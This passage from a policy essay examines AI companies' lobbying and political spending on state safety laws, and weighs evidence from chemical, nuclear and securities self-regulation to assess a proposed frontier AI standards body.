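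Accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed the bill. The Institute found no public stance on it from OpenAI or Meta, while Government Technology, a trade magazine, called both companies among the bill's most vocal opponents. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had not opposed the bill and had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards".

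In an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or had signed a framework such as the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI had done both. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a three-person nonprofit that helped draft SB 53, said this would "gut" the bill.

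The EU code is a demanding substitute. But OpenAI said its federal agreement covered tests of capabilities that matter to national security, and such tests do not protect whistleblowers or inform the public. Kwon could accurately say that OpenAI had not asked for the bill's defeat, but Calvin's description is closer to what the request would have meant for a company with a federal agreement.

### New York's RAISE Act

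New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

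Hochul signed a compromise version of the RAISE Act on 19 December. Technology lobbyists won changes that brought the law closer to California's, while the bill's sponsors secured stronger rules on reporting incidents, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The signed version dropped the ban on risky releases and lowered the fines, Field (2025) reported in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for it and asked for federal legislation, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*.

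One of the opponents, the AI Alliance, itself has members from several sectors, including companies such as Meta and IBM and universities such as New York University and Cornell. Field estimated that it spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements against the bill. The advertisements may have reached more than two million people, and in them the Alliance warned that the bill would "stifle job growth". Field asked nine of the universities whether they knew about the campaign, and none had commented by publication.

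In its letter to legislators, the AI Alliance (2025) objected that developers of open models can't control what others do with them. It also argued that the amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of a model's risk. Both are serious points about how the bill is drafted. Its supporters could answer the first by noting that a developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, which makes assessing it before release more important.

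The Alliance wrote that it represented academic experts and nonprofits as well as developers. The AI Alliance Association, apparently the trade association the nonprofit works with, signed the letter, but few readers would notice the extra word in its name. The AI Alliance acknowledged on its campaign page that the act exempted universities' academic research, so the universities had less to lose than the companies. The Alliance could still use a university's reputation to help defeat the act, even if a professor there supported it. It could have avoided this by naming the members that approved the letter.

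### Election money

The fight over state laws continued into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with plans for a $100 million network to support industry-friendly politicians, according to Fortune (2025).

The super PAC Leading the Future had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on federal filings, shows that four people gave $75 million of this. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The super PAC's network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed.

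The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's, but this did not protect the company's reputation. They had initially promised $50 million (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). In autumn 2026 Brockman told staff that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and that the couple had no plans to give more, according to a message quoted in Common Dreams' *Stand With the People*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributed the decision to pressure from OpenAI staff. Employees may have more influence over a company's politics than its partners in a safety body do, because the company cannot easily replace them.

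Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) said that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence an election. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the associated super PAC network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

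Anthropic's condition has less effect than it seems to, because one donor's money can free up another's. Suppose a nonprofit plans to spend $40 million of other donors' money on education and $20 million on elections. If it then receives $20 million that it may use only for education, it can move $20 million of the other donors' money from education to elections, doubling its election spending. Outsiders cannot tell whether Public First Action did this.

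The two networks spent the most on the congressional race of Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Sledge, using federal records, put the total at $21.3 million. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June.

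Leading the Future had accepted the modified RAISE Act but still called Bores's views extreme, according to AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators. Such a threat is cheap because the donors may have to carry it out only once. If 100 legislators considering AI bills fear the same treatment, $8 million is $80,000 for each of them.

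But his defeat is weak evidence that the advertisements worked. The field was crowded, and WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported before the vote that the spending seemed mainly to have raised his profile. In November, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won seats in Congress with help from Public First. Public First backed 17 candidates, of whom 10 won. Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 won, but many of its candidates ran in safe seats.

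The table compares the two companies' public statements with what they or their leaders sought and funded.

| Company | Public statement | Lobbying or political money | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025: companies should follow federal and global safety guidelines | August 2025: asked California to accept these in place of its own requirements | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | December 2025: supported the RAISE Act as signed | 2025: its president and his wife gave $25 million to a super PAC that opposed the original bill | *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*; Transformer; AP |
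| Anthropic | September 2025: endorsed SB 53 but preferred federal rules | Earlier in 2025: opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws | Future of Life Institute |
| Anthropic | July 2026: its gifts could not fund election campaigns | 2025–26: its chief executive gave $1 million to a super PAC network that backed Bores | Anthropic; Sledge |

OpenAI's second row shows the sharpest contrast, although it involves personal money and two different versions of the bill. Anthropic's political giving is more consistent with its public support for regulation, but the company isn't neutral, since it may also prefer rules that suit its own products. An official who receives advice from a body that includes both companies has reason to ask who wrote the advice.

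### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

A company's treatment of its opponents also affects whether civil-society groups will work with it. In 2025, at least seven nonprofits said OpenAI had subpoenaed them in its legal dispute with Elon Musk, according to Particle News. Six had no part in the case, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief.

OpenAI asked Encode about its funders and any contact with Musk. It also requested all documents and communications about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI", according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Kwon said Encode had sided with Musk early on and that the company wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with SB 53. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

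OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was paying for campaigns against it, because he owned a competing AI company. But a request for records of payments and messages from Musk would have answered that question. The demand for everything about a state bill went much further, and OpenAI has not explained it convincingly. The effect on small groups may be similar whether or not OpenAI meant to intimidate them. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Other groups reported that insurers had refused to cover them. A nonprofit on a committee with OpenAI might reasonably consider the risk of legal bills and refused insurance before criticising the company.

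### A coalition that did not name its funder

In January 2026 OpenAI and the nonprofit Common Sense Media publicly backed the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (Common Sense Media, 2026). The proposed California measure would require AI companies to check users' ages and protect children from manipulation.

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety groups to endorse its proposals, and some were surprised to learn later that OpenAI was behind the coalition. Futurism's *Open Secrets*, citing a San Francisco Standard investigation, reported that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded it. OpenAI had pledged $10 million to advance the measure, but the coalition's outreach did not mention the company's funding, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*.

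Some of the groups might have endorsed the proposals anyway, since they agreed with the aim. But if they had known who was paying, they could have checked the text for provisions that favoured OpenAI, or asked for something in return. The first email could have disclosed the funding in one sentence. The omission looks worse because OpenAI had recently used subpoenas to find out who funded its critics.

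### The companies' reasons and their critics' answers

Companies often argue that one national law would be better than many state laws. OpenAI warned Newsom of a "patchwork" and noted that compliance costs are harder for start-ups to bear than for large firms. If 20 states each require a different safety report that takes 200 hours to write, a company spends 4,000 hours on reports that may add little to safety. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the final RAISE Act mainly because it largely matched California's law. These two laws are less of a concern for start-ups because they mainly bind large developers.

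Civil-society groups reply that Congress has not passed such a law, so blocking the states leaves companies with few binding rules. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that the state laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line". More than 150 New York parents wrote to Hochul to complain that companies were lobbying against "even the most basic AI safety requirements", according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which helped organise the letter.

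Objections to a bill's wording deserve more sympathy, because a badly worded law can burden companies without making anyone safer. Outsiders can test such an objection by asking whether the company published better wording and whether it supported the bill once legislators had fixed the problem. Anthropic came close to passing this test in 2024 with an earlier California bill, SB 1047, when it raised concerns, helped to shape the final text and then gave cautious support. In New York, OpenAI supported the amended act, but the amendments had removed the act's strictest duty instead of clarifying it.

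Companies also have a right to take part in politics. In 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that the government may not limit corporations' independent spending on elections. Legislators need to hear from the people who build AI. Critics mostly object to the scale of the spending. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants less money in politics, told WUWM that the spending "helps shape who is at the table" when legislators write new laws. Public Citizen, a consumer group, calculated that the AI executives who met President Trump in the week of the White House accord had donated more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects, Common Dreams reported. Outsiders who learn of the donations may trust the accord less, even if every donation was legal.

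### What a body could require of its members

The simplest remedy is disclosure. US federal law makes lobbyists report their clients, spending and the bills they work on, but not whether they support or oppose each bill. Companies can also lobby through associations. The Future of Life Institute traced Meta's opposition to the RAISE Act to Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and a third industry group. A safety body could ask each member to publish its position on every major AI bill, the changes it wants and the positions of its trade associations. The Partnership on AI's funding disclosure about Apple was a start, but it did not cover lobbying. A company would probably not leave over such a rule unless its private position differed greatly from its public one.

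A body could also forbid members to lobby against positions they have agreed to. Race to Zero, a climate campaign backed by the United Nations, introduced a similar rule in 2022, telling members to align their lobbying, including lobbying through associations, with its targets within a year of joining. Companies might respond to such a rule by agreeing to less. If a company would gain $30 million from defeating a bill and values its membership at $5 million, it will leave or, more likely, vote against any position that supports the bill. The body would then adopt fewer positions, though outsiders could take each one more seriously. A milder rule, which lets a company dissent if it publishes its reasons before it starts lobbying, could drive away fewer members.

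Under a recusal rule, a member that is lobbying on a bill takes no part in the body's advice about it. Conflict-of-interest policies rarely go this far. The US tax agency's sample policy for charities covers people who could gain financially from a charity's transactions, but not an employer's lobbying. Recusal need not make companies leave the body, but it does deprive the body of their expertise on the bill. If every laboratory is lobbying on the same bill, nobody who has trained a frontier model will help prepare the advice. The companies could still answer written questions, and the body could publish the answers.

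Finally, a body can avoid taking policy positions. The Frontier Model Forum says it does not lobby, which makes it easier for Anthropic and OpenAI to work together in it while their leaders fund opposing campaigns. Such a rule would also have kept the AI Alliance's universities out of the fight over the RAISE Act. However, the rule does not restrict members' own lobbying. A body that adopts it may also lose groups that joined to change policy, as the Partnership on AI lost Access Now after taking no position on facial recognition.

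Disclosure of members' lobbying is the best place to start, because it is likely to drive away the fewest members and the stricter rules depend on it. Without disclosure, a body can't tell whether a member has contradicted an agreed position or should have stepped aside.

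## When self-regulation survives commercial interests

A safety body's rules work only if members would rather follow them than break them or leave. Companies in other industries have faced this choice for decades, and researchers have measured how some of them behaved.

### Why cheats can outlast honest members

Belonging to a respected body may bring a company customers, friendlier officials or some protection in court, but following the body's rules costs money. A company is free riding if it benefits from the body's reputation without paying that cost. A member can do this by ignoring the rules, and an outsider can do it if the public judges the whole industry together.

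In an invented industry, membership is worth 12 to each company, following the rules costs 10, and a member pays a penalty of 24 if the body catches it breaking them. An honest member gains 12 − 10 = 2. A cheat saves the 10 but risks the penalty, so if the chance of detection is p, it expects to gain

12 − 24p.

That comes to 12 if nobody checks, 4.8 at a 30% chance of detection and 0 at 50%. Honesty yields more only if the chance of detection is above 10/24, or about 42%.

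This threshold doesn't depend on the value of membership, because honest members and cheats both receive it. A more prestigious body therefore attracts more companies but doesn't make them behave better unless it can expel them. If it fines and expels the cheats it catches, a cheat's expected payoff is 12 − 36p, and the threshold falls to about 28%.

| Chance of detection | Gain from honesty | Gain from cheating, with a fine | Gain from cheating, with a fine and expulsion |
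|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 30% | 2 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | −6 |

Expulsion deters cheating much less without the fine. A cheat would then expect a payoff of 12 − 12p, so the body would have to catch more than five cheats in six to make honesty more profitable.

Now suppose a scandal cuts the value of membership from 12 to 9. Honest members would lose 1 by staying, so they leave. If the body fines cheats but does not expel them, a cheat with a 30% chance of detection still gains 9 − 7.2 = 1.8 and stays. This is adverse selection, the tendency of a scheme without strong sanctions to attract and keep the members with the most to hide. Each honest company that leaves makes the group's name worth less to those that remain.

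### Pollution under Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In the United States, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all members had to adopt. The programme listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A board member described the association's approach to slow members as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

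*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. This was possible because US law requires factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals. The study used reports from 3,606 factories, belonging to about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. It also compared each factory's emissions with an estimate of what a factory of its size and type would normally emit, so that large factories would not look dirty just because of their size.

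Members tended to be large, well-known companies that specialised in chemicals. They polluted more than similar companies outside the programme and improved no faster. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a typical member could truthfully advertise a large reduction, even though competitors outside the programme had matched it.

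The results only partly fit the invented example. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving or that dirty ones were rushing to join. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) suggests that leading companies such as Dow and DuPont stayed because they would suffer most if the programme collapsed. In the example, a company that valued membership at 16 before the scandal would value it at 12 afterwards, and would still gain by staying honest. A weak scheme can therefore last for years while the good reputation of its most careful members protects the rest.

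Companies chose whether to join the association, so members and outsiders are hard to compare. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, addresses this by using conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Strict local rules in New Jersey, for example, might make a company more willing to join, but should not directly change its emissions in Louisiana. The method assumes that new technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another. The study found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee compared with similar non-member plants. In several versions of the analysis, their toxic air pollution rose by 7% to 9% relative to those plants.

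Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), which studied 2,963 plants and found that members' safety had improved. One explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and gets into the news, while steady emissions mostly harm the neighbours. An AI safety body may likewise be better at preventing failures that hurt its members, such as the theft of a model's weights, than at preventing harm to other people.

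The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after a major crisis, and less once the industry had set up its programme. The emissions results suggest that outsiders gave members more credit than their pollution records justified. A calmer reaction to bad news is therefore poor evidence for officials or reporters that a body has changed its members' behaviour.

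The association responded to criticism. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, its representative Terry Yosie told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). It made third-party certification of the whole programme compulsory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, compared 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but certification evidently did not produce a large one.

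What the certifier examines may explain some of this. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash described an earlier, optional form of verification under Responsible Care in which verifiers confirmed, for instance, that a company had a written plan for transport accidents but did not evaluate whether the plan worked. An AI auditor who only confirmed that a laboratory had a safety policy would provide just as little assurance.

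### Programmes that expelled members

Lenox also described a study in which he and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 US companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier companies tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies tended to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

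This is what we would expect from the invented example, but four programmes are too few to show that expulsion made the difference. Lenox offered expulsion only as a likely explanation. Industries willing to expel companies may also differ in other ways, such as having customers who care more about pollution.

Nash's account of chemical distributors, which buy from manufacturers and deliver to users, shows how customers and suppliers can matter. Their association suspended several members in 1992 for missing a deadline for self-assessment. It ended three memberships in 1995 and nine more after it introduced compulsory on-site audits in 1998. Responsible Care's managers, by contrast, said they had expelled nobody, although some companies reportedly resigned under pressure to improve.

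The distributors were stricter largely because their suppliers demanded it. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their chemicals, and each manufacturer had been sending its own auditors. One strict audit that every manufacturer would accept saved the distributors time and protected their business. Nash concluded that environmental codes may be most effective when large, well-known companies impose them on their trading partners. She also noted that the distributors were only partly open, since their association announced that it had ended memberships but would not name the companies.

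### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The US nuclear industry is the best-known case of self-regulation that appears to have worked. Electricity companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because one more serious accident anywhere could have ended public tolerance of every plant. The companies also share the financial risk. If an accident costs more than the operator's insurance covers, federal law requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute, by more than $100 million per reactor if necessary.

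The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to each plant about every two years, including experienced staff from other companies. They watch operators at work, interview them and grade the plant. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and few want theirs to be the worst. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade costs the company money even if no regulator sees it.

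When this pressure fails, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. King and Lenox wrote that INPO had twice shown its assessments to the Commission, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. In the best-known confrontation, the Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the plant owner's directors an assessment so critical that the company's top executives soon left.

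Plants became much more reliable over the following two decades, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. Only part of the improvement was due to INPO, because the Commission tightened its own rules in the same period and operators gained experience. Rees himself pointed to INPO's unusual advantages: there were few companies, regulation limited the competition between them, and the Commission served as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

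INPO's success also depended on keeping its reports private, which let plant managers speak frankly but made INPO less useful to civil society. Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project sued to obtain reports that INPO had given to the Commission, but in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Commission to withhold them. The regulator and the insurer had good reason to rely on INPO because they could see its findings, while a campaigner living near a reactor had to rely on the judgement of the regulator and the insurer.

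### FINRA and its critics

Stockbrokers in the United States answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA, must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA's board has more public representatives than industry representatives.

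FINRA can fine a firm or bar a broker from the industry. In 2021 it ordered the trading company Robinhood to pay about $70 million. FINRA's power to expel firms is more important still, because firms that trade for the public generally have to belong. In the invented example, membership was worth 12. If it were worth 500, because no company could do business without it, the threat of a fine and expulsion would make honesty the better choice whenever the chance of detection was above 2%.

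Some critics consider FINRA too lenient. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of US financial advisers in records from 2005 to 2015 had a history of misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found work at another firm within a year. FINRA and its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, also oversaw Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud. The SEC also missed it, so this does not show that a government agency would have done better.

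Others question whether industry expertise justifies the arrangement. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described the predecessor's powers and the SEC's ultimate control over them. It found unpersuasive the usual argument that the industry knows more than a government agency. An agency can hire people from the industry, although it may struggle to match their salaries.

Some brokers make the opposite complaint, that a private organisation should not hold so much power. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel one firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. The ruling makes expulsion slower, but it also better protects honest firms from competitors who want them expelled.

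Evidence beyond these cases suggests that government support helps. Mendoza et al., in *Industry self-regulation under government intervention*, studied one setting where the government backed self-regulation and found that companies with ties to industry bodies broke the law less often than those without. They matched similar companies to reduce the risk that law-abiding ones had been more likely to join. Matching can't remove differences that researchers don't observe, so the finding remains an association.

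### Which conditions AI companies meet

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King, one of the researchers who studied Responsible Care, described what successful schemes have in common. They use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, and give members somewhere to negotiate new rules. Shared exposure to an accident also helps self-regulation work in the nuclear industry, and FINRA has power over companies because they cannot do without membership.

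| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | FINRA | Frontier AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's failure hurts the others | Yes | Yes, severely | To some extent | Yes, but rivals may also gain |
| Someone else inspects members | Optional | Yes | Yes | Pilots at two laboratories |
| Breaking the rules is expensive | Rarely | Yes, through insurance and the regulator | Yes | Under some laws |
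| A public regulator stands behind the scheme | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A serious AI accident would probably bring stricter rules for every AI company, so each has some reason to care how the others behave. But an AI company can also win customers from a rival that has an accident, which most power companies in 1979 could not do because they had local monopolies. Suppose a scandal at one AI company costs a rival 5 through tighter regulation but brings it new business worth 8. The rival gains 3 overall, so it has little reason to help prevent the scandal.

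Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, so they can watch one another far more easily than 1,500 chemical companies could. This advantage shrinks if important developers don't join, because a careless outsider would still damage the members' reputation. An American body could not easily discipline a Chinese developer or recall an open model that people had already downloaded.

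Measurement is a bigger problem. King and Lenox could compare members with outsiders because a public agency had collected the same figures from both, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable public record, since even California's incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. If legislators published just the number and severity of incidents at each company, researchers could eventually test whether members of a safety body had fewer incidents, after adjusting for how many people used each company's models.

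The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI come closer to INPO's inspections than anything the chemical industry had in the 1990s. But INPO inspects every plant regularly, and a poor grade has consequences. An AI company can end its arrangement or ignore the findings. Insurers could discourage this by charging more to cover a laboratory that refuses inspection, and large customers could buy only from laboratories that pass. Nash described a similar demand by Ford and General Motors, which told their main suppliers in 1999 to get certified to an international environmental standard. A few banks and government departments acting together could have as much influence over an AI developer.

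Public regulators already have some power over AI companies, especially under the European Union's AI Act, but that power isn't linked to an industry body's findings. INPO could hand a bad report on a nuclear plant to an agency that could close it. An American AI body with a similar report would have to find a state law that covered the problem, or publish the report and hope that embarrassment would push the company to fix it.

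### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for advanced AI in July 2026. The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three companies were already discussing one before Anthropic's chief executive called on 12 September for coordination on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

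The three companies first wanted federal oversight of their planned standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that this plan stalled because a draft White House executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies then decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its name was tentative, and its planners had considered several well-known people for chief executive.

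A news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but that report remains unconfirmed. Most of what outsiders know about the authority comes from unnamed sources, so they should treat it as a plan until the companies publish a charter or name a chief executive.

Stan reported that the companies had modelled the authority on FINRA. It would write common rules for pre-release tests and incident reports, and decide which outside auditors were qualified. These tasks are needed because the White House accord lets each company choose its own auditor and test. If the authority defined one test and accredited the people who run it, an official could compare results from two laboratories. But the companies being examined would control the body that decides who may examine them. They could reduce this conflict of interest by giving outsiders a majority on the committee that accredits auditors,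 much as public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

The reports set out no enforcement powers. Without these, the authority would resemble FINRA mainly in structure. No law would require a laboratory to join, and no agency would have to approve the authority's rules or act on its findings. Its most obvious sanction would be expulsion, but an expelled laboratory could keep selling its models. In the invented example, a body that could only expel had to catch more than five cheats in six.

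The argument for creating a voluntary body anyway is that the federal government has not acted and the companies understand the models best. The body could begin testing common methods now, and Congress could later write the ones that worked into law. The nuclear industry likewise set up INPO itself in response to an accident, though a federal regulator already existed. A voluntary body would also be better than nothing for a hospital or bank that has to choose a model next year.

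Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said he would rather each company took responsibility for its own models. That would make it clear who is to blame when something goes wrong, and competitors would not have to agree on anything. But outsiders would have to compare safety claims based on different tests, and a careful company would not be protected from the consequences of a rival's accident. If a developer as large as Meta stayed out, the authority would also find it harder to present its standard as normal practice.

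Other critics think the plan asks too little of the companies. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Stan also listed Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, as a critic of industry self-policing. Civil-society critics worry that a private body could become a reason to delay binding rules. MSI Integrity raised the same objection after studying 40 older schemes, and the stalled executive order makes it more pressing because the authority would now take the place of public oversight. When three companies found a body by themselves, the people AI might harm also have no say in how much risk is acceptable.

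The companies could address much of this in the charter. They could support a law that gave a public agency power over the authority's rules, and agree that their own approval would lapse if they lobbied against it. They could also require the authority to tell regulators about any serious breach and to publish the name of any member it expelled, which the chemical distributors would not do. Leaving these matters for later would repeat the early history of Responsible Care, whose members adopted its principles more than a decade before enforcement began.

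### Antitrust law and the fear of a moat

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that such arrangements could amount to "moat digging", in which large companies write rules that keep smaller competitors out. Pitofsky raised a similar concern as FTC chairman in the 1990s, warning in his speech *Self-Regulation and Antitrust* that self-regulation could let companies damage rivals "they fear they cannot defeat in the marketplace".

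In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring used a standards vote to block a competing product. A private association was about to approve plastic pipe in its electrical code, which many local governments adopted as law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approval, and they won by four votes. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law applied to their conduct, even though they had followed the association's rules. AI laboratories could do something similar with less effort if they alone wrote the tests. For instance, a standard that required months of checks by biology specialists could exclude a small company whose model has almost no ability in biology.

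Ferguson's warning is a good reason to design the authority carefully, but a weaker reason not to create it. Pitofsky also argued that rigid or outdated interpretations of antitrust should not block well-intended self-regulation, and that clear and fair procedures could prevent abuse. The authority could apply its most expensive tests only to models with dangerous capabilities, let smaller developers vote on standards, and allow appeals to someone outside the industry. If a requirement still burdened newcomers, the authority should be able to explain which danger the requirement reduced.

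Antitrust law also weakens enforcement. King and Lenox noted that it often limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another, which helps explain why the chemical industry enforced its own rules gently. A group of laboratories that fined a rival, or persuaded cloud companies to stop serving it, could face an antitrust suit. Securities self-regulators have more freedom because the SEC supervises them, and courts have sometimes accepted that supervision in place of ordinary antitrust scrutiny. When the laboratories' federal plan stalled, they therefore lost possible legal protection as well as a source of public trust.

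Members could still sign contracts agreeing in advance to place money with an independent trustee, who would pay it to a research fund if an outside panel found a serious breach. Lawyers would need to check even this arrangement, but it would look less like one competitor punishing another, because rivals would neither judge the case nor receive the money.

### Common limits on development

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further and proposed common limits on how companies develop AI. Such limits would give each company a much stronger reason to cheat than a testing standard does, because they would require all companies to hold back together, while a testing standard lets any company continue at full speed if its models pass.

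Suppose a laboratory gains 30 if everyone keeps to a limit, because a serious accident becomes less likely, but loses 200 if a rival secretly breaks the limit and takes its customers. It should agree only if it thinks the chance of a breach is below 30/230, or about 13%. Trust built through meetings is unlikely to justify that confidence when companies have this much at stake. They would need inspectors who could see how each laboratory used its computers and detect a hidden training run before it finished.

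The antitrust problem would also be more serious. Competitors can fairly easily defend an agreement on how to test their products, but an agreement to delay or restrict those products is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Lenox suggested that governments could permit some coordination of this kind to solve the free-rider problem, while watching for companies using it to raise prices or exclude newcomers. For AI, a public authority would have to decide that a limit served safety and supervise how companies applied it. The draft executive order proposed much less, and it did not get through the White House.
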